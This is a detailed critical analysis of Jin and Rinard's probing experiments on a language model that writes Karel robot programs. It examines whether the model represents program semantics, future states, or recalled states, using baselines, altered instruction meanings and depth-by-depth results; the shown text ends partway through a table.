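In their 2023 and 2024 studies, Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's state one and two instructions ahead. They take the results as evidence that the model represents what its program will do before it writes those instructions, and describe this as a kind of intent. There is reasonable evidence that the activations contain some information about future states, but much of that information could come from the finishing grids, which are in the prompt.

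### What counts as a future state

Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the specification determines the model's whole program in advance. Every later state therefore has a definite value, and the probes test whether a small classifier can read that value from the activations.

Suppose the model is writing `turnRight, move, turnLeft, move` for a robot that starts facing north with no obstacles nearby. The model has written `turnRight` and is about to write `move`.

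| State | Unwritten instructions it depends on | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Last state reached | none | (0,0) east |
| Current state | `move` | (1,0) east |
| One step ahead | `move, turnLeft` | (1,0) north |
| Two steps ahead | `move, turnLeft, move` | (1,1) north |

Even the "current" state depends on an instruction that has not been written yet, but the model generates that instruction from the same activations that the probe reads. The state one step ahead is a better test of foresight because it also depends on `turnLeft`, which the model will generate from activations it has not computed yet.

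In Jin and Rinard's 2024 results, the scores of the probe with two hidden layers fall gradually over these four states, from 85.6% for the last state reached to 82.3%, 79.2% and 77.3% for the other three.

### The no-change baseline

A probe can score well on a future state even if the model represents only the current one, because the robot's state often stays the same. Marker instructions never change the abstract state, and turns do not change the offset. Jin and Rinard therefore compare the probes with a baseline that takes the true current state and predicts that it will not change.

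| | Current state | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| No-change baseline | 100.0% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

Only the probe with two hidden layers beats the baseline, and only for states two steps ahead, where it leads by 1.7 points. For states one step ahead, it falls 4.7 points below the baseline.

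The baseline is hard to beat in one respect because it starts from the true current state, including the effect of an instruction the model has not written yet. The probes have to read that state from the activations, and the best of them scores only 82.3%. A probe could therefore pick up real information about the future and still score below the baseline.

In another respect, the baseline may be too easy to beat. Jin and Rinard describe it as the best possible predictor without information about future states, but this is true only if "no change" is always the most likely outcome. A robot that has turned but not yet moved may well be about to move. A predictor fitted to regularities like this could beat the baseline, and would need only 1.7 points more to match the best probe.

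Jin and Rinard's second argument is that the baseline's accuracy falls faster than the probes' accuracy. Over two steps, the baseline loses 24.4 points and the best probe loses 5.0. On its own, this comparison is weak evidence, because the baseline starts at 100% by definition and has further to fall. The accuracy of a probe that ignored the model state and always gave the most common answer would hardly fall, even though such a probe would contain no information about the future of any particular program.

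A fairer comparison is with a probe that reads the current state as well as the best probe does and then predicts no change. If its misreadings were unrelated to whether the state was about to change, and never came out right by luck, its scores would be

0.823 × 0.839 ≈ 69% one step ahead

0.823 × 0.756 ≈ 62% two steps ahead

The actual scores are about 10 and 15 points higher, which favors Jin and Rinard's interpretation. But the misreadings may well be concentrated in programs with a lot of moving and turning, where the state is also more likely to change. In the extreme case, a probe that predicted no change could reach about 82% one step ahead and 76% two steps ahead. The actual score is below the limit one step ahead and just above it two steps ahead. A more direct test would score the probes only on cases where the state changes, since the no-change baseline always fails on these.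 The 2024 study does not report these scores.

The scores for future states also rose with generative accuracy over the second half of training. For the probe with one hidden layer, the R² between the two was 0.878 one step ahead and 0.874 two steps ahead. As with the current state, a strong correlation is unsurprising because both quantities rose over the same period.

### The 2023 test on facing

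The 2023 study has a cleaner test because Jin and Rinard worked out the best possible guess about the robot's future facing from its true current facing. Three of the five instructions leave the facing unchanged, so for random programs, "no change" should be right 60% of the time one step ahead. Two steps ahead, it is right if neither instruction is a turn or if two opposite turns cancel out:

(3/5)² + 2 × (1/5)² = 44%

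Jin and Rinard fitted the best guess directly to the test data and found upper limits of 62.2% and 40.7% on its accuracy. They compared these limits with the linear probe's accuracy in the cases where a probe had correctly read the current facing.

| | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess from the true current facing | 62.2% | 40.7% |
| Probe, when right about the current facing | 68.4% | 61.0% |

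The probe scores higher at both distances, by 6.2 and 20.3 points. Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations contain information about future facings beyond what can be inferred from the current facing.

The two rows cover different cases, which gives the probe some advantage. The best guess is scored on all cases, but the probe is scored only on those where it read the current facing correctly, and the future facing may be easier to predict in those cases too. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose the facing stays the same over two steps in 60% of cases in one half of the data and 20% in the other, so that guessing "no change" is right 40% of the time overall. If the probe reads the current facing correctly in 90% of cases in the first half and 50% in the second, "no change" would be right in about 46% of the cases that remain, still far below 61%. The test therefore supports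 the claim that the activations contain information about future facings, though it doesn't show where that information comes from.

### The model's own programs and the reference programs

If the activations reflect the program the model is going to write, they should be less informative about a different program. Jin and Rinard tested this in the 2024 study by feeding the model the reference programs one instruction at a time, instead of letting it choose the instructions. They then trained and tested new probes on the resulting activations.

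By the end of training, semantic content was lower for the reference programs than for the model's own programs, especially for current and future states. The gap grew as the model became better at writing correct programs. Earlier in training, the linear probe had often done better on the reference programs. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model's representations are better aligned with the programs it writes under greedy decoding. They add that the reference programs are random, which limits how well any representation could predict their next states.

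Some of this gap is unavoidable. Suppose a specification fits both `putMarker, turnLeft, move` and `turnLeft, putMarker, move`. Before the first instruction, the model has received only the specification, so its activations are the same whichever program is the reference. If the model then generates `putMarker`, a probe that correctly predicts the resulting state will be wrong about the facing direction when the reference program begins with `turnLeft`. The gap in the current state may therefore reflect only which instruction the model generates next.

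The gap in later states does not require a plan either. Greedy decoding avoids unlikely choices, so given the specification and the general pattern of the programs, the model's program is easier to predict than a random one. The model's programs also tend to be shorter than the reference programs, and the offset is easier to read near the start of a program. Semantic content was lower for the reference programs even in past states, which require no anticipation, so general difficulty probably accounts for part of the gap.

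### Intention or destination?

Jin and Rinard write that their results suggest the model encodes "what it *intends* to say ahead of its generation". In the 2023 study, they compare this to human speech, which many researchers think begins as a message in the mind that the speaker then puts into words. On this interpretation, the model determines at least part of the robot's route before generating the instructions for it.

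A simpler explanation is that the probe detects the robot's destination in the activations. The finishing grids show where the robot must end up and which way it must face. In the example above, the state two steps ahead is (1,1) north, which is also the robot's state in the finishing grid, so a probe could get it right even if the model had not planned a route. The model needs the destination to write a correct program, so the activations very likely contain it. The finishing grids also narrow down the states just before the end, since the robot has only a few instructions left to get there.

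This could explain the whole of the 2023 result. Going by the lengths of the reference programs in that test set, the last state of a program makes up about 33% of the states one step ahead and 37% of the states two steps ahead. The model's programs were shorter, so its shares were probably higher. Suppose a probe recognized every last state, read its facing from the finishing grid without error, and did no better than the best guess on all the others. Its accuracy would be

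0.33 + 0.67 × 0.622 ≈ 75% one step ahead

0.37 + 0.63 × 0.407 ≈ 63% two steps ahead

Both figures are above the real probe's scores (68.4% and 61.0%). No real probe would be this good at detecting last states, but the calculation shows that the finishing grids contain enough information to close the gap. These grids matter less in the 2024 study, whose programs are longer. If the model's programs in that study had the same lengths as the reference programs, last states would make up about 20% of the states one step ahead and 22% of those two steps ahead. Even so, scores for future states fall to 52–57% when Jin and Rinard blank the finishing grids and feed in the reference programs.

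A control for this problem would be a classifier of similar size that is given the grids and the instructions written so far, but not the model's activations. Sion (2026) argues for such controls in *Before the Choice* because a probe may reconstruct a future path from the prompt or from the model's observed choice. Using small symbolic worlds, Sion tested whether a language model's activations revealed paths the model did not choose. The probe scored 2.0% on matched pairs of cases, while a baseline using only the text and the observed choice scored 19.5%. Jin and Rinard report no such comparison for Karel.

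Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small Transformers to find a path through a network of numbered points from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The set-up is similar to Karel in that the goal is known in advance. On short paths with two intermediate points, the activations computed before the model began its answer contained more information about the second point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that there is less uncertainty near the goal and that the model may work backwards from it. When there were two correct paths, these activations also shared several times as much information with the correct path the model did not take as with a decoy path. Activations can therefore contain information about a possible continuation that the model will not produce, so not everything a probe finds should be called an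 "intention".

Studies of rhyme go further by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes too. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets. According to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the model represented the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the second line. Suppressing this representation made other rhymes, such as "habit", more common and changed the words leading up to them. Maar and colleagues found similar effects in 23 open models using a simpler intervention. But a rhyme can be predictable from activations that the model does not use to choose it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in large models from three families. When they replaced these activations with ones from a couplet with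 a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the new rhyme, in 63% of cases at the best layer. The other models still relied on the rhyming word in the first line, much as the Karel model could rely on the finishing grids. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts something as planning only if the representation causes the later word and also shapes the words that lead up to it. Jin and Rinard's evidence about future states comes entirely from probes, so it does not meet this standard.

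## Is it the model or the probe that knows what the instructions mean?

A probe trained on the robot's true states could learn the rules of Karel itself. The model would then only need to supply the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis.

Suppose the model state records only "started north, then `turnRight`, `move`", and not the robot's position. A probe trained on enough examples could still learn that `turnRight` adds a quarter turn and that `move` adds one space in the direction the robot faces, and so correctly answer "(1,0), east". The probe's score would be high even if the model had learned nothing about what the instructions do.

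In an interview with MIT News, Jin compares the probe to a forensics analyst who has to find the robot's movements in a pile of data. If the pile contains only the raw instructions, a clever analyst could still work out the movements by following them.

### Running the same programs under new meanings

Jin and Rinard test the hypothesis by changing what the instructions do after the model has finished writing:

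1. They keep the model's programs and the model states exactly as they were.
2. They rerun each program from the same starting grids, but with different meanings for the instructions. This produces a new trace.
3. They train a new probe to predict the new states from the old model states.
4. They compare its score with that of the original probe.

If exec<sub>alt</sub> stands for the new rules, the new trace follows

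*s*′<sub>*i*</sub> = exec<sub>alt</sub>(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>, *s*′<sub>*i*−1</sub>), with *s*′<sub>0</sub> = *s*<sub>0</sub>

If the model state contains only a list of instructions, the new probe should learn the new rules about as easily as the original probe learned the real ones, because a list alone doesn't favor any particular meaning. The two scores should then be similar. If the model state contains the robot's true position and facing, the new probe's score should be lower, because its task is harder: it has to convert the true state into a different one.

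The 2024 study uses two sets of alternative meanings:

| Instruction in the program | Original meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
| `putMarker` | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
| `turnRight` | turn right | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move | move | turn left |

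Flip only exchanges left and right. The adversarial meanings change all five instructions, and no instruction handles markers any more.

Jin and Rinard set two conditions for a fair change of meanings. First, the change may only reassign operations that already exist in the language, so it cannot introduce a new one such as "jump three spaces diagonally". A new operation might be harder for any probe to learn, so we could learn little about the model from a lower score. Second, the change must preserve the way instructions combine into a program. Running the instructions in reverse order, for example, would violate this condition, because a probe that reads a record would then need a different procedure and not just different rules.

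The table below shows `turnRight, move, turnLeft, move` rerun under all three sets of meanings. The robot starts facing north with no obstacles nearby, and offsets again list steps east, then steps north.

| After instruction | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0,0) north | (0,0) north | (0,0) north |
| `turnRight` | (0,0) east | (0,0) west | (0,1) north |
| `move` | (1,0) east | (−1,0) west | (0,1) west |
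| `turnLeft` | (1,0) north | (−1,0) north | (0,1) north |
| `move` | (1,1) north | (−1,1) north | (0,1) west |

Under flip, the robot takes the mirror image of its original route and ends one space west instead of one space east. Under the adversarial meanings, it moves north once and then turns on the spot, so its route has no obvious relation to the original.

### How far the scores fall

At the end of training, every probe scores lower under the alternative meanings. The table gives semantic content for the current state, with the drop from the original score in brackets. (Because of rounding, one drop differs by 0.1 from the scores shown.)

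| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% (5.9) | 53.1% (10.1) |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% (2.3) | 66.7% (12.4) |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% (1.7) | 76.1% (6.2) |

The adversarial drop is larger for all three probes. Jin and Rinard expected this if the model represents the true state, because a mirrored route is much easier to derive from the original route than an adversarial one is. They reject the syntactic record hypothesis based on the size and statistical significance of the drops.

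The p-values test whether the gap between the original and alternative scores is related to generative accuracy over the second half of training, not whether the final drops differ from zero. For the current state, the gap under flip widens significantly as the model gets better at writing programs, whichever probe is used (p ≤ 0.012). The adversarial gap also widens significantly for the linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer, but not for the probe with two hidden layers (R² = 0.252, p = 0.169).

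Jin and Rinard run the same test for two past and two future states, for 30 trends in all. Five are not significant at the 5% level. Three come from the two-hidden-layer probe under the adversarial meanings, for the current state and both past states. The other two come from the one-hidden-layer probe under flip, for both past states. The other 25 trends use the same few snapshots of a single training run as the earlier correlations, so their p-values are probably too small as well.

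The 2024 study gives no margin of error for the final drops, the smallest of which is only 1.7 points. A rough calculation suggests that even this drop is too large to be explained by the random choice of test cases. Even if each of the 10,000 test specifications counted as a single observation, a score near 80% would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. Retraining a probe from different random weights could also shift its score, but the study does not report by how much.

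The linear probe provides some of the best evidence that the meaning is represented in the model rather than worked out by the probe. Over the second half of training, its score for the true states rose closely in line with generative accuracy (R² = 0.904), while its score for the adversarial states had no significant correlation with generative accuracy (R² = 0.004, p = 0.878). If the model had only come to represent the instructions themselves more clearly, both scores should have improved. The contrast is weaker for probes with hidden layers, because their adversarial scores also rose.

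### The false peak early in training

The comparison with flip also corrects for the misleadingly high scores of the babbling phase. When the model wrote only `pickMarker` instructions, for example, the robot neither moved nor turned under either set of rules. Both probes had to predict the same states, so they got nearly the same score.

Jin and Rinard found that the gap under flip stayed near zero throughout this phase, since a few repetitive programs are about equally easy to learn under either set of meanings. A control should give this result when the probe, rather than the model, has learned the instructions' meanings.

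The adversarial meanings are less useful at this stage. The gap is noisy and often negative, meaning the probe did better on the adversarial states than on the true ones. This can happen with a program of repeated `move` instructions. Under the original rules, the robot's offset depends on where it meets an obstacle, but under the adversarial rules `move` is a left turn, so the robot spins on the spot and its offset is always zero.

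### The 2023 version

The 2023 study ran the first version of the experiment, using the adversarial meanings with a linear probe for the robot's facing. The alternative score was well below the original for the current state, both past states and both future states. For the past states, it was barely above the 25% that random guessing would give. Jin and Rinard take this as a sign that the model state directly represents the true facing.

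They also tried three other reassignments:

| Instruction in the program | Swap | Shift | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pickMarker` | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
| `putMarker` | pick up a marker | turn right | move |
| `turnRight` | turn left | turn left | pick up a marker |
| `turnLeft` | turn right | move | put down a marker |
| `move` | move | pick up a marker | turn right |

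Each of these sets of meanings uses every original operation exactly once, so two of the five instructions turn the robot, as in real Karel, compared with four under the adversarial meanings. The original meanings still gave the highest score in every case and the adversarial meanings the lowest. The differences were largest for the current and past states. For the state two steps ahead, Shift scored only slightly below the original. The drop in the 2023 study therefore does not depend on one choice of new meanings or on having more turning instructions.

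Swap has the same effect on the robot's facing as flip, because marker instructions never turn the robot. Jin and Rinard found it notable that Swap did not score much higher than the other alternatives, since the mirrored facing is so simply related to the true one. For a linear probe, though, the relation is not simple. If the robot has made an even number of net quarter turns, its true and mirrored facings are the same. If the number is odd, they are opposite. Four cases are enough to cause trouble:

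| Started facing | True facing now | Mirrored facing now |
|---|---|---|
| north | east | west |
| north | west | east |
| east | east | east |
| east | west | west |

In the first row, "started north" would have to shift a linear probe's answer from east towards west, and in the second row from west towards east. A linear probe can't do both, even if the model state contains the true facing and the starting direction, but a probe with a hidden layer can. This probably explains why the drop under flip in the 2024 study shrinks from 5.9 points to 2.3 and then 1.7 as the probes get larger.

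This makes flip a particularly good test for the linear probe. If the model state contained only the starting direction and a list of turns, swapping the roles of `turnLeft` and `turnRight` would convert one task into the other, and the probe should do equally well on both. The lower score under flip is expected if the model state also contains the true facing in a form that the probe can read directly.

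### Why random labels would not work

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the usual control for a probe's own abilities. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that predict parts of speech from the internal activity of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

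| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The hidden layer barely helps the probe on the real task but makes it much better at memorizing. Hewitt and Liang conclude that researchers should interpret results from such probes cautiously. Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents selectivity as a way to check whether a representation really encodes a property.

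For Karel, the corresponding control would give each program state a random label. Jin and Rinard point out that this destroys the structure of the program. Under the real rules, the state after `turnRight` follows from the state before it, and a probe that has learned the rule can apply it to programs it has never seen. Random labels follow no rule, so a probe would fail on new states whether it reads the robot's position directly from the model or works it out by executing a record of the instructions. Both kinds of probe would look highly selective, so the control could not distinguish them.

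Following Hewitt and Liang's recipe exactly would not help either. Their labels depend only on the word, and Karel has just five instructions, so the probe would only have to recognize the next instruction and recall one of five labels. That is far easier than tracking a robot. Alternative meanings avoid both problems because they change only the rules. The new states still come from running a program one instruction at a time, so a probe that can execute a record can still do so.

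A more general weakness of random-label controls is that their scores depend on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a part-of-speech control task on a language model with random weights, and accuracy on the random tags fell substantially. If the score had depended only on the probe, changing the model should have made no difference. Alternative meanings share this weakness. A probe's score under flip also depends on the model state, so it does not measure what the probe contributes by itself. Subtracting 80.6 from 82.3 therefore does not show that the model is responsible for only 1.7 points.

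### Only a record, or a record as well?

A drop in the score is evidence against the model state containing only a record, but the model state could still contain both a record and the robot's state, and there are strong reasons to think it does.

One reason is mathematical. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard Transformers of the kind that generate text, two different prompts have zero probability of producing exactly the same final representation at the last token. This holds both when the weights are random and after any finite amount of ordinary training. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in existing models and found no two with the same representation. They recovered 20-token prompts from the hidden activations of GPT-2 Small without error, although this required the activations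 at every token. The theorem does not cover an average over layers like the one Jin and Rinard use, but the same reasoning probably extends to it.

The model state therefore almost certainly contains enough information to reconstruct the grids and the instructions, and from those the robot's state under any set of meanings. An ideal probe would score 100% under the original, flip and adversarial meanings alike, even if the model had learned nothing about Karel. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues had made a similar point about grammar in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They showed that, under mild assumptions, a model's representations of a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. They suggest that researchers study how easily a probe can extract the information instead of how much there is. The drops in the Karel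 experiment are best understood as showing that small probes, trained in a particular way, can extract the true states more easily than the alternative ones.

The probe with two hidden layers still reaches 80.6% under flip, but this score doesn't show how it gets its answers. It could be executing a record of the instructions with left and right exchanged, or it could be reading the robot's true state and reflecting it. Besides the true offset and facing, reflection requires only knowing whether the robot started out facing along the north–south or the east–west axis. If it started out facing north or south, the probe has to reverse the sign of the east–west offset and swap east and west in the facing. If it started out facing east or west, the probe does the same with north and south.

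Reflection fails when an obstacle blocks one route but not the other. Suppose the earlier example has an obstacle directly east of the starting space. Under the original meanings, the first `move` fails and the robot ends at (0,1). Reflecting (0,1) gives (0,1), but under flip the path to the west is clear and the robot ends at (−1,1). The third feature, whether an obstacle is ahead, is even harder to infer by reflection, because the robot and its mirror image usually face different spaces, so the probe needs information about the layout of the grid.

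Even on an empty grid, the true final state does not always give a probe enough information to work out the final state under the adversarial meanings. The programs `turnRight, move, turnLeft, move` and `move, turnRight, move, turnLeft` both end at (1,1) facing north under the original meanings. Under the adversarial meanings, the first ends at (0,1) facing west and the second at (−1,0) facing west. Jin and Rinard suggest that the probe may learn a single conversion from true states to adversarial ones, because with one hidden layer the drop is similar for the current state and the two future ones (12.4, 13.4 and 13.4 points). The example shows that no such conversion can be exact.

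Even so, the probe with two hidden layers does well on adversarial states, especially past ones:

| State | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two before the current state | 85.4% | 84.0% | 83.1% |
| One before the current state | 85.6% | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Current state | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |
| One step ahead | 79.2% | 77.6% | 69.8% |
| Two steps ahead | 77.3% | 75.6% | 65.6% |

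Semantic content is a geometric mean, so a score of 82.5% requires the probe to get the adversarial facing right at least 56% of the time (0.825³), more than twice the rate of random guessing, even if it is always right about the offset and obstacles. Marker instructions turn the robot under the adversarial rules but don't change its true offset or facing, so a probe this accurate very likely has access to information about the instructions themselves. For past states, it can apply scrambled rules to that information almost as well as it can predict the true states, which is close to what the syntactic record hypothesis predicts.

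The clearest evidence that the model does more than record the instructions comes from the smaller probes, which have less capacity to execute instructions themselves. For the largest probe, the adversarial drop is only two or three points for past states and grows to 11.6 points for the state two steps ahead. The finishing grids could explain some of this growth, because they help a probe predict the true future states much more than the adversarial ones. In the causal follow-up, Jin and Rinard criticize their earlier test for letting the model see the finishing grids and for using adversarial meanings that may be harder to predict. When they blanked out the finishing grids in the 2024 study, the drop under flip almost disappeared.

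## Is the model working out the states or recalling ones it has seen?

The experiments with altered meanings do not rule out the possibility that probes succeed only because the model recalls the robot's states from its training text. Jin and Rinard call this the retrieval hypothesis in their 2024 study. Recalled states would follow the original meanings, so probes would read them more easily than altered ones, and the model would still pass the experiments.

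Their example is the program `turnRight, move, turnLeft`. If the training set also contained `turnRight, move`, the shorter program's final grids would show where the robot is after those two instructions, which is also a middle state of the longer program. The model could then recall that state without knowing what either instruction does on its own.

The model could hardly have memorized whole grids, because the starting grids are random. But it could have memorized the net effect of a string of instructions, for example that `turnRight, move` leaves the robot one space to the right of where it started. This would work better for facing than for the offset, because an obstacle can block a `move` but not a turn.

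### Keeping short programs out of the training set

The 2024 training programs all have at least six instructions, so none of them ends at depths 1 to 5, where depth is the number of instructions that have run. Jin and Rinard argue that the model therefore cannot retrieve states at these depths, and that if the probes can read them, the model must have inferred them from what the instructions do.

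From depth 6 onwards, recall is possible, but the training set includes a much smaller share of the longer programs. There are 5<sup>*L*</sup> programs of *L* instructions. In the causal follow-up, Jin and Rinard say they sampled training lengths uniformly from 6 to 10, which gives about 100,000 training programs of each length.

| Instructions | Different programs | Average copies in training | Share seen at least once |
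|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 6.4 | over 99% |
| 7 | 78,125 | 1.3 | 72% |
| 8 | 390,625 | 0.26 | 23% |

If the model relied on recall, the probes should do best at depth 6, a little worse at depth 7 and much worse at depth 8.

Even short programs can be hard for a system that has not seen them in training. In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) retrained Bunel and colleagues' Karel system on its original data, then tested it on new programs that contained only the five basic actions. It solved 73.1% of the tasks made from eight-action programs but only 16.0% of those made from a single action. The same system had scored 99.2% on the action-only programs in the original test set. Shin and colleagues found that every program in the original data had at least two actions and at least one `move`, which probably explains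 part of the gap.

Jin and Rinard's 2024 model did much better on short programs than the earlier system. About half of its test specifications come from programs of one to five instructions. To reach its overall accuracy of 92.4%, the model must have solved at least about 85% of these, even if it solved every specification from the longer programs. The comparison is rough because the earlier system had to handle the full language, and its programs also had to work on a sixth, hidden pair of grids. The 2024 model may also have solved some of the short-program specifications with longer programs.

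### Facing by depth

Jin and Rinard report each probe's final accuracy for each feature and depth, using programs the model wrote. They leave out depths that account for less than 1% of the data, so the results stop at depth 8. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a baseline for random programs that always guesses the robot still faces the way it started. After *k* random instructions, this guess is right with probability (1 + 2 × 0.6<sup>*k*</sup> + 0.2<sup>*k*</sup>) / 4.

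| Depth | Linear | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Guess: starting facing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7% | 76.7% | 89.1% | 60% |
| 2 | 47.9% | 76.4% | 87.3% | 44% |
| 3 | 49.8% | 76.7% | 86.8% | 36% |
| 4 | 50.5% | 78.8% | 87.3% | 32% |
| 5 | 51.5% | 79.7% | 87.1% | 29% |
| 6 | 59.9% | 82.1% | 87.6% | 27% |
| 7 | 59.2% | 79.1% | 84.3% | 26% |
| 8 | 51.7% | 69.8% | 75.0% | 26% |

The result at depth 5 is the best evidence here against pure recall. No training program ends at this depth, and guessing does poorly, yet the best probe is right 87.1% of the time. Depth 1 is a much weaker test, and the linear probe does worse there than guessing would on random programs.

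The two weaker probes peak at depth 6, the first depth at which a training program can end. Jin and Rinard take this as a sign that the model recalls some states. The linear probe's scores fit the coverage of the training set well. They jump by 8.4 points at depth 6, stay high at depth 7, and fall at depth 8 to almost exactly their depth-5 level. The best probe shows no such jump. Jin and Rinard suggest that the model stores recalled results in a simple form that even a weak probe can read, and that a stronger probe gains little from them because it can also read the states the model has worked out.

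The peak could also come from the finishing grids in the prompt. No training program ended before the sixth instruction, so the model may rarely end its own programs earlier. In that case, depth 6 is also the first depth at which many states are final, and a probe could get the robot's facing in those states from the finishing grids. The scores at depth 8 are also hard to interpret, because only the model's longest programs reach that depth, and these may come from the most difficult specifications.

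### Offset and obstacles by depth

Four of the five instructions never change the robot's offset, so guessing "no offset" for a random program is right at least 80% of the time at depth 1 and at least 0.8<sup>*k*</sup> of the time at depth *k*. Blocked moves and routes that return to the start make this guess right slightly more often.

| Depth | Linear | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Guess: no offset (at least) |
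|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 92.9% | 93.3% | 80% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 85.2% | 85.7% | 64% |
| 3 | 64.0% | 80.1% | 80.3% | 51% |
| 4 | 61.4% | 76.9% | 77.3% | 41% |
| 5 | 60.1% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 33% |
| 6 | 60.9% | 73.7% | 73.6% | 26% |
| 7 | 58.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 21% |
| 8 | 57.1% | 62.2% | 62.9% | 17% |

Accuracy falls steadily with depth, apart from a small rise for the linear probe at depth 6. Jin and Rinard consider this consistent with a model that runs the program step by step, since a mistake at one step carries into the next. A model that relied on recall should do better once it reached the depths covered by the training set.

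But the offset also becomes harder to guess with depth, whatever method the model uses. One instruction can leave the robot in only two places, its starting space or the space ahead, while eight instructions can leave it in dozens. The best probe doesn't get much worse relative to the guess. It makes 67% fewer errors than the guess at depth 1, 63% fewer at depth 5 and 55% fewer at depth 8. Its accuracy on facing barely changes between depths 1 and 6, although mistakes about facing should also carry over from step to step. The falling offset scores are therefore weak evidence for step-by-step execution.

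The guesses in both tables are for random programs, and the model's own programs seem to turn and move the robot less often. The no-change baseline scores 83.9% one step ahead in the model's programs. In random programs it would score about 81% at most, even if obstacles blocked half of all moves and the answer to "is an obstacle ahead?" never changed. Guessing is therefore probably easier in the model's programs than the tables suggest. If each instruction left the offset unchanged 90% of the time, "no offset" would be right 59% of the time at depth 5 and 43% at depth 8. The best probe would still be ahead by 16 and 20 points, but the linear probe would have almost no advantage at depth 5.

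For obstacles, accuracy hardly changes with depth. The linear probe scores between 73.0% and 76.0%, and the best probe between 78.2% and 80.5%. Jin and Rinard do not report how often the way ahead is clear. However, a linear probe can learn to ignore the model state and always give the more common answer, so the linear probe's score suggests that this answer is probably right no more than about 75% of the time. If the true figure is close to 75%, the best probe scores only about five points higher than it would by always giving that answer. Most of the evidence that the model can infer states at depths 1 to 5 therefore comes from facing and offset.

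### Can padded programs get around the safeguard?

A training program can end in the same state as a shorter program if its extra instructions have no effect on the robot. For example, `turnRight, move` followed by four `putMarker` instructions is six instructions long but produces the same final grid as `turnRight, move` alone.

Padding like this is common. For example, 240 six-instruction programs consist of `turnRight` and `move`, in that order, plus four marker instructions in any positions. They appear an average of 6.4 times each, which gives about 1,500 training texts that show the offset and facing produced by `turnRight, move`. For any given five-instruction program, the training set also contains about 13 texts that add a single marker instruction to the end. Jin and Rinard's claim that retrieving the early states is "impossible" is therefore too strong.

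However, the model would have to select the right training programs to use. The text `turnRight, move` does not match `turnRight, putMarker, move, pickMarker, putMarker, putMarker` word for word. To apply the result of one to the other, the model has to treat marker instructions as irrelevant to the robot's position, which is already part of what those instructions mean.

A cruder kind of memory could avoid this requirement at depth 5. About 32 of the six-instruction training texts begin with any given five-instruction program. The last instruction is a marker instruction in about 40% of them, a left turn in 20%, a right turn in 20% and a `move` in 20%. The most common final state in these texts is therefore usually the state after five instructions. A model could produce that state by remembering the most common final state for each opening, without knowing any rule.

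This method works badly near the start of a program. After a single `turnRight`, at least five more random instructions follow before the finishing grid. With five instructions and nothing blocking the robot, it ends up in its starting space, facing the way it did after the `turnRight`, in about 9% of cases. It ends up in the same space but a quarter turn to the left in about 8% of cases, and a quarter turn to the right in about another 8%, so the correct state barely stands out. A model that used this method should do much better at depth 5 than at depth 1. The weaker probes are three to five points more accurate on facing at depth 5, but the best probe is slightly more accurate at depth 1.

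The order of the training text also makes simple recall less likely. The finishing grids come before the program, so training never rewards the model for producing the grid that results from instructions it has just read. Padding does not make recall a complete explanation, but it shows where the model could learn the rules. For example, by comparing programs that differ only in their marker instructions, the model could learn that these instructions do not move the robot.

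The model might still have learned the net effect of each short string of instructions separately. There are only 3,905 programs of one to five instructions, few enough for a model with 350 million parameters to store. One could test this by comparing the probes' accuracy on the offset when an obstacle blocks a `move` with their accuracy when the path is clear. A stored net effect would give the wrong offset in many blocked cases, while a model that followed the robot through the grid could get them right. The 2024 study does not separate these cases.

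Jin and Rinard also argue against retrieval by comparing the model's own programs with the random reference programs. The reference programs resemble the training programs more closely, so recall should work better on them, but the probes score lower. This argument is persuasive mainly for past states, where the model has already read all the relevant instructions. Even there, the reference programs are longer, which could explain part of the gap.

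### Blanking out the finishing grids

Jin and Rinard's experiment with blank finishing grids and reference programs also shows how well the model follows a program without knowing the robot's destination. The model never saw text like this in training, but the starting grids and the instructions are enough to work out every state the program has reached.

The table gives semantic content for the probe with two hidden layers.

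| State | Own programs, finishing grids visible | Reference programs, finishing grids blank |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the current state | 85.4% | 81.6% |
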